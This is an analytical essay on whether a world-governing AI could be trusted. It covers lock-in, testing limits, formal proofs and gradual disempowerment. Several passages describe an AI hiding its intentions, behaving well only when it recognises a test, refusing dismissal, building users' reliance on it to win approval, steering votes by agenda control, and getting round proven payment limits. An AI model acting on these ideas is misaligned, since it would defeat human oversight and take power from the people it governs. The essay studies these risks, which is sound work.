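In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Since Plato, they had mostly asked instead who should rule, and answered with the wise, the good or the people. Popper thought that no society could count on getting good rulers. He divided governments into those that people can dismiss without bloodshed, for instance at an election, and those they can remove only by a successful revolution.

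Voters can read a candidate's programme and look at her record, but they cannot check what she would do in every crisis of the next four years. The second premise of the asymmetry argument is therefore true of human governments too, and people accept these governments because they can vote them out. If the power to remove a president is enough, an AI that people can remove might not need stronger guarantees either.

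This is a serious objection to the third premise, that people need other, stronger grounds for trusting what they cannot check. The premise leaves out the possibility of correction. A better version would be that people need stronger grounds for trusting whatever they can neither check beforehand nor correct afterwards.

Popper's standard still requires some evidence in advance, because people have to know that the ruler will leave when dismissed. In an old democracy, they have seen earlier presidents leave, and they know that a president who refused would need help from soldiers and officials, who might not give it. With an AI, they would be relying on a claim about how it would act in every situation where they might want to dismiss it. This claim is much narrower than the claim that the AI will govern well, and people who disagree about pensions could still agree on what counts as leaving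 office. But they would have to be right about this claim before giving the AI enough power to refuse dismissal.

Popper thought the choice of ruler still mattered even when people could remove a bad one. He advised them to look for the best leaders while preparing for the worst. A president can start a war in her first month, even if she later leaves office on time.

### Rulers that nobody can remove

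Some sovereigns, such as Arbital's autonomous AGI, would be designed so that no one could dismiss them. Builders might want this because anyone who can dismiss a sovereign may also be able to take control of it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines how long such a ruler could last. It defines a feature of the future as locked in once a wide range of possible outcomes has become much narrower. Human tyrants have to delegate work to people with goals of their own, but an institution run by AI could automate every task its survival depends on.

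The institution could also keep its goals from changing. Digital error correction can preserve a file almost perfectly, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. If the AI systems doing the daily work might have drifted from their original values, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask for its judgement. It could also ask several copies with slightly different experience and take a majority vote. If each of five copies had an independent one-in-ten chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If the institution had military and economic dominance, it could watch for anyone building a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that it could probably pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

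Nobody has the power to correct such a ruler, so r is close to zero. If people also cannot check its policy beforehand, c is low as well, and the expected harm is close to pH. Since H could be the loss of almost everything people value, people are protected only if p, the chance that the AI is flawed, is very small. Popper's objection therefore does not weaken the third premise when the sovereign cannot be removed.

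However, *AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible, and allows that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could not later change. It also points out that an institution can be built to resist every influence except the decisions of certain people. Builders could use the same methods to protect a constitution under which voters can dismiss the AI, and some stability of this kind may be necessary for liberal democracy to last. A world-governing AI could therefore still be removable, but its builders would have to get the means of removing it right the first time.

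Dismissing a ruler also does not undo its decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* gives human extinction as one example of lock-in. Another is a wave of space settlement in which independent groups leave in different directions and can never again be brought under common rules. An AI could permit such settlement in its first year in office and still leave on schedule in its fourth. Lock-in might not need a deliberate decision, since values could stop changing once new technologies no longer disrupted society and people no longer died and were replaced by others.

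Irreversible decisions limit how high r can be. In the dosing guide example, if a tenth of the harm were beyond repair, the agency would expect at least 10 injuries without a review, however good it was at correction. Even a removable AI should therefore need approval before it does anything irreversible, much as many constitutions require a legislature's consent for war. It could still make the many decisions that people can revisit without approval. But people would have to recognise which decisions are irreversible when they are made, and nobody recognised this about the petrol car in 1908. People would also have to remain able to govern without the AI, or they could not safely dismiss it.

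## Why a governing policy cannot be fully tested in advance

The second premise of the asymmetry argument holds that nobody can evaluate the policy of a world-governing system before it takes effect. A driverless taxi also runs on a policy. Nobody approves each turn of the wheel, and the software has to handle combinations of streets, weather and other drivers that its developers never saw, yet people can still learn a great deal about how well it drives. A defense of the premise therefore has to explain why governing is harder to test than driving.

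### What a driving record can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's figures imply that the cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,024. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the numbers were about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The comparison adjusts for which parts of each city the cars drive in most.

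An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities studied, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

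Driving suits this kind of evaluation. Self-driving cars make many short, similar trips, and a crash in Phoenix does not cause one in Atlanta, so each trip is close to a separate trial. Most crashes do limited damage, so a company can learn from them. Human drivers on the same streets serve as a comparison group, and nobody disputes that fewer injuries are better. A world government would have one long term of office instead of millions of trips. Its decisions would affect one another, and its worst mistakes could be irreversible.

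Even a good driving record covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Its good results on ordinary streets did not predict the trouble with freeway construction zones that led to its recalls. Before Waymo releases new software, it decides whether the software is safe enough by using a "safety case", a formal argument that draws on many kinds of evidence, rather than this driving record.

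### Too many histories to try

Suppose a government has to answer 300 yes-or-no questions in a row. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is roughly 20 billion times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI that always gave the same answer in the same circumstances would follow only one of these sequences if outside events were fixed. But if each decision is followed by an event that can go either way, such as an epidemic that spreads or dies out, the AI could face any of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories, and its policy determines what it would do in each of them.

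The fact that nobody could test every possible history is, on its own, a weak reason for the second premise. A program that adds two 150-digit binary numbers also has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, yet engineers can prove it correct for all of them. Sampling can work on very large sets too, as when a poll of a thousand voters measures the opinion of a hundred million. The number of histories becomes a serious obstacle when a few unusual ones matter a great deal and the testers can't tell which they are.

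### Disasters too rare to sample

If a surgeon has performed an operation 300 times without a certain complication, the risk of that complication could still be as high as 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the general rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

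The rule comes from the chance of a clean record. If each case independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that all n go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The probability of a clean record falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, and would be lower still if p were larger than 3/n.

Each year in office is a natural trial of a government. Fifty years without a nuclear war would show only that the annual risk is probably below about 6 percent. Showing that the risk is probably below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a war. A peaceful record also does little to distinguish a dangerous ruler from a safer one. If the annual risk is 1 percent under human government and 2 percent under an AI, the chance of 30 years without a nuclear war is 74 percent under human government and 55 percent under the AI.

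The same difficulty affects driving when the event is rare enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers, when the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. Estimating their rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles if it was similar to that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but its published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not establish how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone.

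Aircraft engineers have long faced this problem. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for some equipment. Littlewood and Strigini justify this requirement by noting that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such reliability. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

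Fixing faults during the tests does not save enough time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the rest appear less and less often. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs and estimated that 23 would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long run without failure should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the system, and the system has worked for a time t, then the chance that it works for a further time s is

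t / (t + s).

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, an AI that had governed for ten years without a disaster would have a 20 percent chance of going another 40 years without one. Greater confidence requires strong evidence from other sources.

A developer's past successes provide some evidence that its next system will govern well. If a method of building systems has succeeded n times out of n, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that every success rate was equally likely at the outset. After nine AI rulers that had all governed well, the tenth would have about a 91 percent chance of doing so. The remaining 9 percent chance of failure would be acceptable for most products, but few people would accept it in a ruler of the world. The figure also assumes that the tenth system and its circumstances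 are like those of the other nine.

### Situations that arise only in office

Governments could try an AI in a few provinces before giving it more power. For example, they could put it in charge of hospitals in ten of twenty provinces, chosen at random, and compare the results with the other ten after five years. This would be good evidence about routine administration, which, like driving, offers many similar cases and a comparison group. The second premise is therefore false if it means that people can learn nothing about a governing AI in advance.

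But the most important questions might not arise in a trial limited to one province. People may want to know, for example, whether the AI would accept dismissal once it controlled the army, the power stations and the banks. In the trial it controls none of these, and the national government can take back the hospitals whenever it likes. If the AI leaves quietly, it may be because it respects its limits or because it has no alternative. Giving it an army would make the test more realistic, but if the AI failed, people might have no way to end the test.

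An AI with wide powers would also change the behaviour of the people it governs, so after twenty years it would be governing a society that its own decisions had shaped. Banks elsewhere might hardly notice if it rescued failing banks in one province, but if it did so worldwide, bankers everywhere might take bigger risks because they expected a rescue. Companies would hire staff to study its decisions and find ways round them, and families would plan their children's education around the jobs it seemed likely to support.

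By then it would be hard even to tell whether the AI was governing well. The heart drug trial had a placebo group, and people can compare a national government with its neighbours, but they would have no other government to compare a world government with. If incomes doubled during its first twenty years, some people would credit the AI and others would credit inventions already on the way. Historians could only compare what happened with their estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

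### When the AI recognises a test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. An AI that understood its situation could also behave differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to, and some current models already write that they may be in a test.

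The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an AI recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it passes all 30,000 tests, only about 300 of them provide evidence of how it would govern. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 1 percent, instead of the 0.01 percent that the testers might have reported. To calculate this limit, they would need to know how often the AI recognised the tests, and an AI hiding its intentions would have reason to hide this too.

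Even a sincere AI can behave differently in a test than in real use. It might order a city's evacuation in an exercise, where no one has to move, but hesitate when millions of people would have to leave their homes.

### No agreed pass mark

Even if people knew everything an AI would do in office and everything that would follow, they would still have to decide whether that counted as governing well. For example, an AI might raise life expectancy by three years and abolish most private medicine in the process. People would disagree strongly about whether this was a success, and no further test could settle the disagreement.

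Some philosophers argue that good results would not be enough to give an AI the right to govern. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on David Estlund's argument that being an expert does not make someone the boss. A doctor may know better than a patient what is good for the patient, but that does not give the doctor the right to give orders. Joseph Raz's account is more favourable to a capable ruler. He held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and that they may judge this from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost points out that people must then be able to assess the record themselves, which may be impossible when the ruler is far more capable than they are.

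It would be hard to test only for the failures people would agree on, such as human extinction, mass killing or a ruler who refuses to leave office, and leave disputed questions such as private medicine to politics. Those failures are too rare to sample or could occur only once the AI had power. A trial could cover thousands of decisions on matters such as waiting lists and school places, but people disagree much more about what counts as success in those decisions.

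### Asking the AI what it will do

The preview that Bostrom suggested, in which a sovereign describes its actions before taking them, would let people reject a bad plan.

Any description of an AI's plans that people had time to read would leave out most of the details. If the AI expected to make a million decisions in a year, an official reading roughly one a minute for 2,000 hours would get through 120,000. The AI would have to summarise, which means judging which details people would care about. Katja Grace argues in *Superintelligence 15* that this works only in a middle range, where the AI suspects that some feature of its plan might bother people but isn't sure. If it is wrong about their values and doesn't know how, it has no reason to point out the detail that would make them refuse.

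For example, an AI might plan to move elderly people from small towns to large, well-equipped care centres. Its preview could accurately report longer lives, shorter waits and lower costs. But if the AI had never grasped that people want to grow old near their friends, the preview might not mention that those friends would be 200 miles away. An AI that understood this might not have made the plan.

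People could ask questions about the plan and have rival AI systems search all of it for anything objectionable. This would help whenever a rival understood something about human values that the governing AI did not, though systems with similar training may share the same gap. It would help less with the parts of the policy that no plan contains, such as how the AI would respond to an emergency it doesn't expect.

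With regular previews, people could review each of the AI's decisions in these emergencies as it came up. The AI would then work much more like a genie, and the first premise would apply to each of its proposals. Grace thinks a daily check might be only a small burden, while having people follow every choice about how the AI uses its resources could slow it down badly. She adds that even small burdens might prevent such a system from competing with more autonomous ones, especially if the checks are mainly meant to avoid terrible but improbable outcomes.

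### Simulated government

Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish extreme reliability for one kind of system, which works slowly in use but runs quickly in tests. If software receives one input a month and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, a test that would take over a million years for an aircraft's controls takes 16 days.

A world government might seem to be a system of this kind, since it makes its largest decisions over months or years. Suppose a computer could simulate a decade of AI rule in one second. To show that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 per decade, testers would need 30,000 simulated decades without a catastrophe, which would take just over eight hours to run.

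But somebody has to build the simulated world and judge what happens in it. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts were now whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the method for judging answers could be trusted. If there is a 1 percent chance that a simulator omits the cause of a real catastrophe, running it for another million decades does not reduce that chance.

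A simulator would have to predict accurately how billions of people would respond to an unfamiliar ruler, and what effects the AI's inventions would have. A superintelligence might design a material or an organism unlike anything that exists, and the simulator's builders would need much of the AI's knowledge to predict what it would do. The results would also be hard to judge. Fifteen people could assess all 30,000 simulated decades in a year if they spent an hour on each, but in an hour they would notice little beyond obvious disasters. An AI that could tell a simulation from the real world might also behave well only in the simulation.

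Simulation is still worth doing, because a policy that regularly causes famine in a crude model of the world is probably flawed. But simulation is much better at rejecting bad policies than at showing that one is safe.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Proof could avoid the problem of sampling, since a theorem can cover every case at once. Some people object that Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, makes this impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

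A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Suppose a program counts as harmful if it ever sends an order to launch a missile. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P without letting it send anything and then, if P finishes, sends the order. The new program is harmful exactly when P halts, so checking it would show whether P halts.

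Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it leaves open whether people can check a particular governing AI. A government needs to check only the system it is thinking of installing, and its checker could answer "don't know" and reject any system it can't decide about. Mathematicians can prove a great deal about particular programs, as they did for the proof checker con-leche. Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that, for aircraft, formal verification becomes tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Developers train the neural networks behind current AI and have mostly not designed them to be formally verified. That is a serious practical obstacle, but Rice's theorem does not make it permanent.

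Engineers could more easily prove that a small program follows its rules than prove the same about the AI itself, and that program could check the AI's actions before they take effect. For example, a treasury might route every payment through software that releases more than a billion dollars only with the legislature's digital signature. A proof that the software always enforces this rule would hold regardless of the AI's abilities or goals.

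Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, not to the system in the real world. Even if a proof showed that an AI obeyed a payment limit, the AI could make a thousand payments just below it, persuade legislators to sign for larger ones, or get a company to spend the money for it, all without making the proof false. Builders could close some of these gaps with more rules, but a rule such as "never start a war" is much harder to write down because there are so many ways to provoke another country into starting one. Proofs can therefore show that an AI keeps certain fixed limits, but not that it governs acceptably within them.

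### Estimating rare behaviour from a network's internals

Some researchers hope to learn how often an AI would do something terrible without waiting for it to happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by a researcher at the AI alignment research organisation ARC, describes a plan to calculate this from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers would record each new structure as it forms during training and use these records to improve an estimate of how the network behaves. They would combine this estimate with a description of the situations the network will meet to calculate a probability of catastrophic failure, which developers could then train the network to reduce.

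The central rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, each of which has either an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone examines a million of them and finds 1,000 more of the even kind. A pollster would scale this up and predict an excess of about a million overall. An estimator of the kind ARC wants would start from a reason to expect a balance and add only the 1,000 observed. By the same standard, a million tests in which an AI behaved well would be evidence about those million cases, and people would need an explanation in the AI's weights before extending it to others.

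So far the method works on simple cases. For one basic type of network with random weights and random inputs, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. But the post says the researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to correct an estimate. They have spent little time on realistic inputs. They also need a mathematical definition of a good outcome, which the post calls the most neglected part of the programme. A network's workings might also be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training.

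The plan allows researchers to learn about the network's future inputs by ordinary sampling, on the grounds that training may have shaped the network to fool people but nothing has shaped nature to do so. That is reasonable when the inputs come from a chatbot's users, but an AI that governed would help bring about the situations it later faced, so records from before it took office would be a poor guide to them.

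### Constitutions that nobody tested

Human governments face many of the same objections. The United States adopted its Constitution without testing it first, and Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president rule by emergency decree, a power that helped destroy the republic within fifteen years. If people can reasonably adopt a constitution on such limited evidence, it seems unfair to demand more evidence for an AI.

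Human governments already put the whole world at risk. The leaders of countries with nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could test in advance what they would do in every crisis. This weakens, but does not remove, the objection that a world government is different because of its scale. When a country's constitution fails, other countries can learn from the failure, take in refugees and sometimes help to rebuild. If a world government failed, there would be no other countries to do this.

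A second difference is speed. A human government usually needs months to pass an important law, which gives opponents time to read it and organise. An AI could issue thousands of regulations faster than anyone could read them. Its builders could slow it down by requiring a waiting period before any new rule took effect, except in emergencies. The government would then lose some of the benefit of a fast ruler, and would have to stop the AI from declaring emergencies at will.

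The division of power is harder to replace. A president who wants to cancel an election needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. If copies of one AI fill all the posts, they have the same blind spots, so they may all fail to stop the same abuse.

Using a different AI for each branch would help, though perhaps less than people expect. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of the same program. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that even long tests may not reveal such a link between failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not show it.

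Rost argues that a large gap in ability would also weaken the human checks. Legislatures can safely delegate decisions to central banks because they can monitor the bankers, judge their performance and take the power back. Courts, elections and public debate all require people to understand roughly what their rulers are doing, so these protections would deteriorate together if people no longer could. Rost thinks better institutions might still limit an AI's scope and help government cope with failures, but sees no institutional solution when citizens cannot follow the reasons for decisions, or when a ruler permanently has power to interfere in their lives that they cannot effectively control.

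People also know far more in advance about human rulers. The framers of the US Constitution had never seen it in operation, but they had seen colonial assemblies, state governments and a weaker federation, and they had centuries of evidence about how ambitious people behave in office. Littlewood and Strigini thought that confidence beyond what testing can supply requires this kind of prior knowledge, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent rulers.

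The comparison with constitutions shows that it can be reasonable to accept a government whose policy nobody has fully tested, if there are other protections. Most of these would be weaker under an AI that governed the whole world. Countries could preserve more of them by handing over control in steps, much as Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers changing a trusted machine one part at a time. A government might hand over hospital rotas first, then drug purchasing, then part of the health budget, and keep people in every other post to judge the results.

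## How separately approved outputs can add up to government by AI

Handing over control in small steps lets people judge each step, but it can also leave an AI in charge without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose a government never installs a sovereign but uses a task-limited AI to draft the health budget, a pensions bill, a forecast of hospital admissions and a shortlist for chief medical officer. Officials examine each output and can reject it. If they accept nearly everything for ten years, the AI's policy will have produced the country's budgets, laws and appointments, although nobody approved that policy as a whole.

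If this can happen, the contrast behind the asymmetry argument fails in practice, because the government made every check the first premise requires and still ended up with something like a sovereign.

### Why approvals do not add up

Good proposals can be bad in combination. An official in the health ministry approves closing a village clinic because patients can take the bus to the next town. An official in the transport ministry approves cancelling the bus because few people use it. Each decision makes sense if the other service stays, but together they leave the village without access to a doctor. Two hundred proposals contain 19,900 pairs that might interact like this, and reviewers who barely have time to read the proposals won't check every pair.

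Earlier approvals also change what it is reasonable to approve next. Once the ministry has closed three small hospitals and built a large one, it makes sense to move the surgeons to the large one. Even an official who would have rejected the whole plan has no good reason to reject this part of it.

Refusing the AI's work also becomes harder over time. In the first year, a ministry that dislikes the AI's budget can ask its own staff to write another. Ten years later, those staff have retired or changed jobs, and the ministry has to choose between the AI's budget and no budget.

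### Two hundred small cuts

A reviewer can apply a sensible rule perfectly to each proposal and still lose control of the combined effect of the proposals. Suppose a government makes 10,000 significant decisions a year. At first people make all of them, meaning that they weigh the alternatives and could choose differently. An AI then proposes a series of reorganisations, each of which would transfer some decisions to the AI. The reviewer rejects any proposal that would cut the number of decisions people make by 1 percent or more.

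The first proposal cuts it by 0.9 percent, to 9,910, so the reviewer approves it. Every later proposal also cuts what is left by 0.9 percent. After n approvals, the share that people still make is

0.991ⁿ.

The share of decisions still made by people is about 64 percent after 50 approvals, 40 percent after 100 and 16 percent after 200. The 200th proposal transfers only about 15 decisions to the AI, so it looks more modest than the first, which transferred 90.

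The reviewer's false acceptance rate is zero because no proposal broke the rule. A stricter rule of the same kind would not help much, because if the reviewer allowed cuts of no more than 0.1 percent, about 1,800 cuts would have the same effect.

The 16 percent figure does not show which decisions people kept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to recover it. By this standard, the government may be safe at 16 percent, provided none of the 200 proposals gave away the power to reverse the others.

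### Reliance that grows with use

People can hand over decisions without approving any transfer at all. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk. A fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows its advice, and after each round the new fraction is

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ how fast reliance fades. If reliance never fades and η is 0.009, the part of a person's behaviour that does not follow the advice shrinks by 0.9 percent a round. Someone who started out fully independent would be down to 16 percent after 200 rounds, as in the example of the cuts.

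An adviser that developers reward for approval may have a reason to encourage this, because people who rely on it tend to question it less. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. It also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts 5 percent less than the one before, so the gain totals 0.097 points over 14 later rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and 0.102 over 15, which is more. The adviser's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in a session of 15 rounds, but to build some in a session of 16.

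Checking each message for undue influence would not reveal the change. No message can move behaviour by more than the current value of ε, so every message passes a test that allows that much influence, even while ε rises. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, so it probably describes tired officials better than curious ones.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on predicted orders

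In their exchange on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky considered an AI that guesses most of the approvals. Christiano started with a genie that is safe as long as it consults people. He then described a "pseudo-genie" that consults them only occasionally, at random, and otherwise predicts what they would have said and acts on that. If the genie would ask a ministry 1,000 questions a year, the pseudo-genie might ask ten and predict the other 990 answers. Christiano wanted to know what safety the genie had gained from having people give those 990 answers.

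His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie would cause a catastrophe only if it predicted people inaccurately, or if the genie would have caused one too. His strong claim was that, if people behaved sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could add to the danger. He thought such errors would be easy to avoid, because an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that people won't give orders that will get them killed. He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person whose orders the AI is predicting.

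Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim. He added the condition that people must answer the hundredth question the same way whether or not they had seen the previous 99.

He argued against the strong claim by imagining ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which holds white balls. This was a reasonable inference from nine answers, but the person sees it as a ridiculous mistake. The barrels stand for human values that nobody could work out from what people have said so far.

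He was more worried about small errors that accumulate. Suppose people would raise some vital objection in about one round out of a hundred. The best guess for any single round is that they will not object. A pseudo-genie that always made this guess would be right 99 percent of the time and would never register the objection. If each round were independent, real people would have a 63 percent chance of raising the objection at least once within 100 rounds, and a 99 percent chance within 500.

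Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that someone who had stayed silent for 99 rounds would almost certainly object in the hundredth, so a prediction that left out the objection would be a bad one. He answered that there might be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds. A pseudo-genie could avoid part of the problem by choosing each answer at random, with the probability that a person would give it. If it had the probabilities right, it would object about as often as people do, but the barrels example shows how it could get them wrong.

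Yudkowsky and Christiano did not settle how well an AI worth building could predict people. Yudkowsky expected most such systems to be unreliable at the most critical moments, while Christiano thought that people's ordinary understanding of one another was already more than enough. Yudkowsky also suspected that they disagreed about whether minor flaws add up to disaster, as when one cold seal destroys a space shuttle. Christiano attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research.

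Yudkowsky's case for real approvals depends on people objecting at some point. The reviewer of the 200 cuts is a real person but never objects, because no single proposal gives them a reason to. Asking people more often would have helped only if someone had also shown them the total.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might keep giving up control even if no AI seeks power. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages needs those citizens to be healthy and educated. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would have much less reason to do what its citizens wanted.

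Competition discourages close human oversight, because a company that insists on it may lose business to rivals that don't, and firms stop training people for work they expect AI to do. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the usual ways of correcting such problems to weaken at the same time. Voters might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits to influence laws and public opinion.

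In the milder outcome people stay rich, but less and less of the economy responds to what they want. In the worse one they can't afford land or energy, because AI systems have more profitable uses for both. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

People can face competition from AI well before it works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. An official who drafts without AI would then look slow beside a colleague who uses it. The study also cautions that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself.

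### RAND's model

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has tried to make this kind of loss measurable. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to model a decision by its decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle the matter if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

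A board of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members can settle a question. If two copies of an AI that always vote together replace two members, the three remaining people can still decide anything if they agree, and any one of them can win by siding with the AI. If a third copy replaces another member, the AI decides everything. This last replacement looks no bigger than the others, but it leaves a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, which is the model's end state.

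In the model, people can lose influence because they stop taking part in decisions or because AI systems join the group that decides. An AI without a vote can also gain power by controlling the agenda. The next table shows how three parties of equal size might rank four hospital budgets.

| Party | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Plan A | Current budget | Plan C | Plan B |
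| Green | Plan B | Plan A | Current budget | Plan C |
| Blue | Current budget | Plan C | Plan B | Plan A |

An AI chooses which plans the three parties vote on. It first offers plan A, which Red and Green adopt. It then offers plan B, which Green and Blue prefer to A, and finally plan C, which Red and Blue prefer to B. A majority approved each change, yet all three parties like the final budget less than the one they started with. If they had known the order in advance, Red and Green could have stopped at plan A, although Green would have had to vote against plan B, its favourite. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes a subtler kind of agenda control, in which people never learn about the options that the AI left out.

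Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be permanent: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. These arguments are empirical and do not follow from the mathematics, which describes the end state but does not show that any government is heading there. The measure of who belongs to the decisive coalition matters most, because a human dictator would also be a single decisive coalition.

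The model is hardest to apply to advice. If a ministry's officials accept every recommendation from an AI adviser, the ministry still has only human members on paper, and someone has to judge when the AI has in effect become a member.

### Objections to the thesis

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on work by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need either misaligned AI or a few people who end up with most of the power. After wages disappeared, people would still receive income from the companies and other assets they owned, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. If AI is aligned, presidents and company heads could also ask it whether they were about to lose control and get a truthful answer. The notes rate scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration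 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The notes add that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good, since human rulers are often selfish and incompetent, and that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve this kind of problem.

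Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects from a sociological perspective that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. These scenarios depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, and organise against it, before AI has had its full effect. The result might be reversals and major conflict instead of a smooth decline.

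These are good reasons to doubt that all of humanity will drift into powerlessness, but they are weaker as a defense of the contrast between tasks and government. If a few owners and ministers keep control, everyone else still lives under a policy they never approved. Small changes also give opponents little to organize against, since people seldom protest a cut of 0.9 percent. The claim that a handover could be good holds only if the AI is aligned, and people would need strong grounds for believing that it is, which is the stronger guarantee required for a sovereign under the asymmetry argument.

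### How governments use AI advice

Governments use AI's advice, though they are still far from letting it write their budgets and choose their officials. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. A US State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves staff about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department now also trains new diplomats to use AI.

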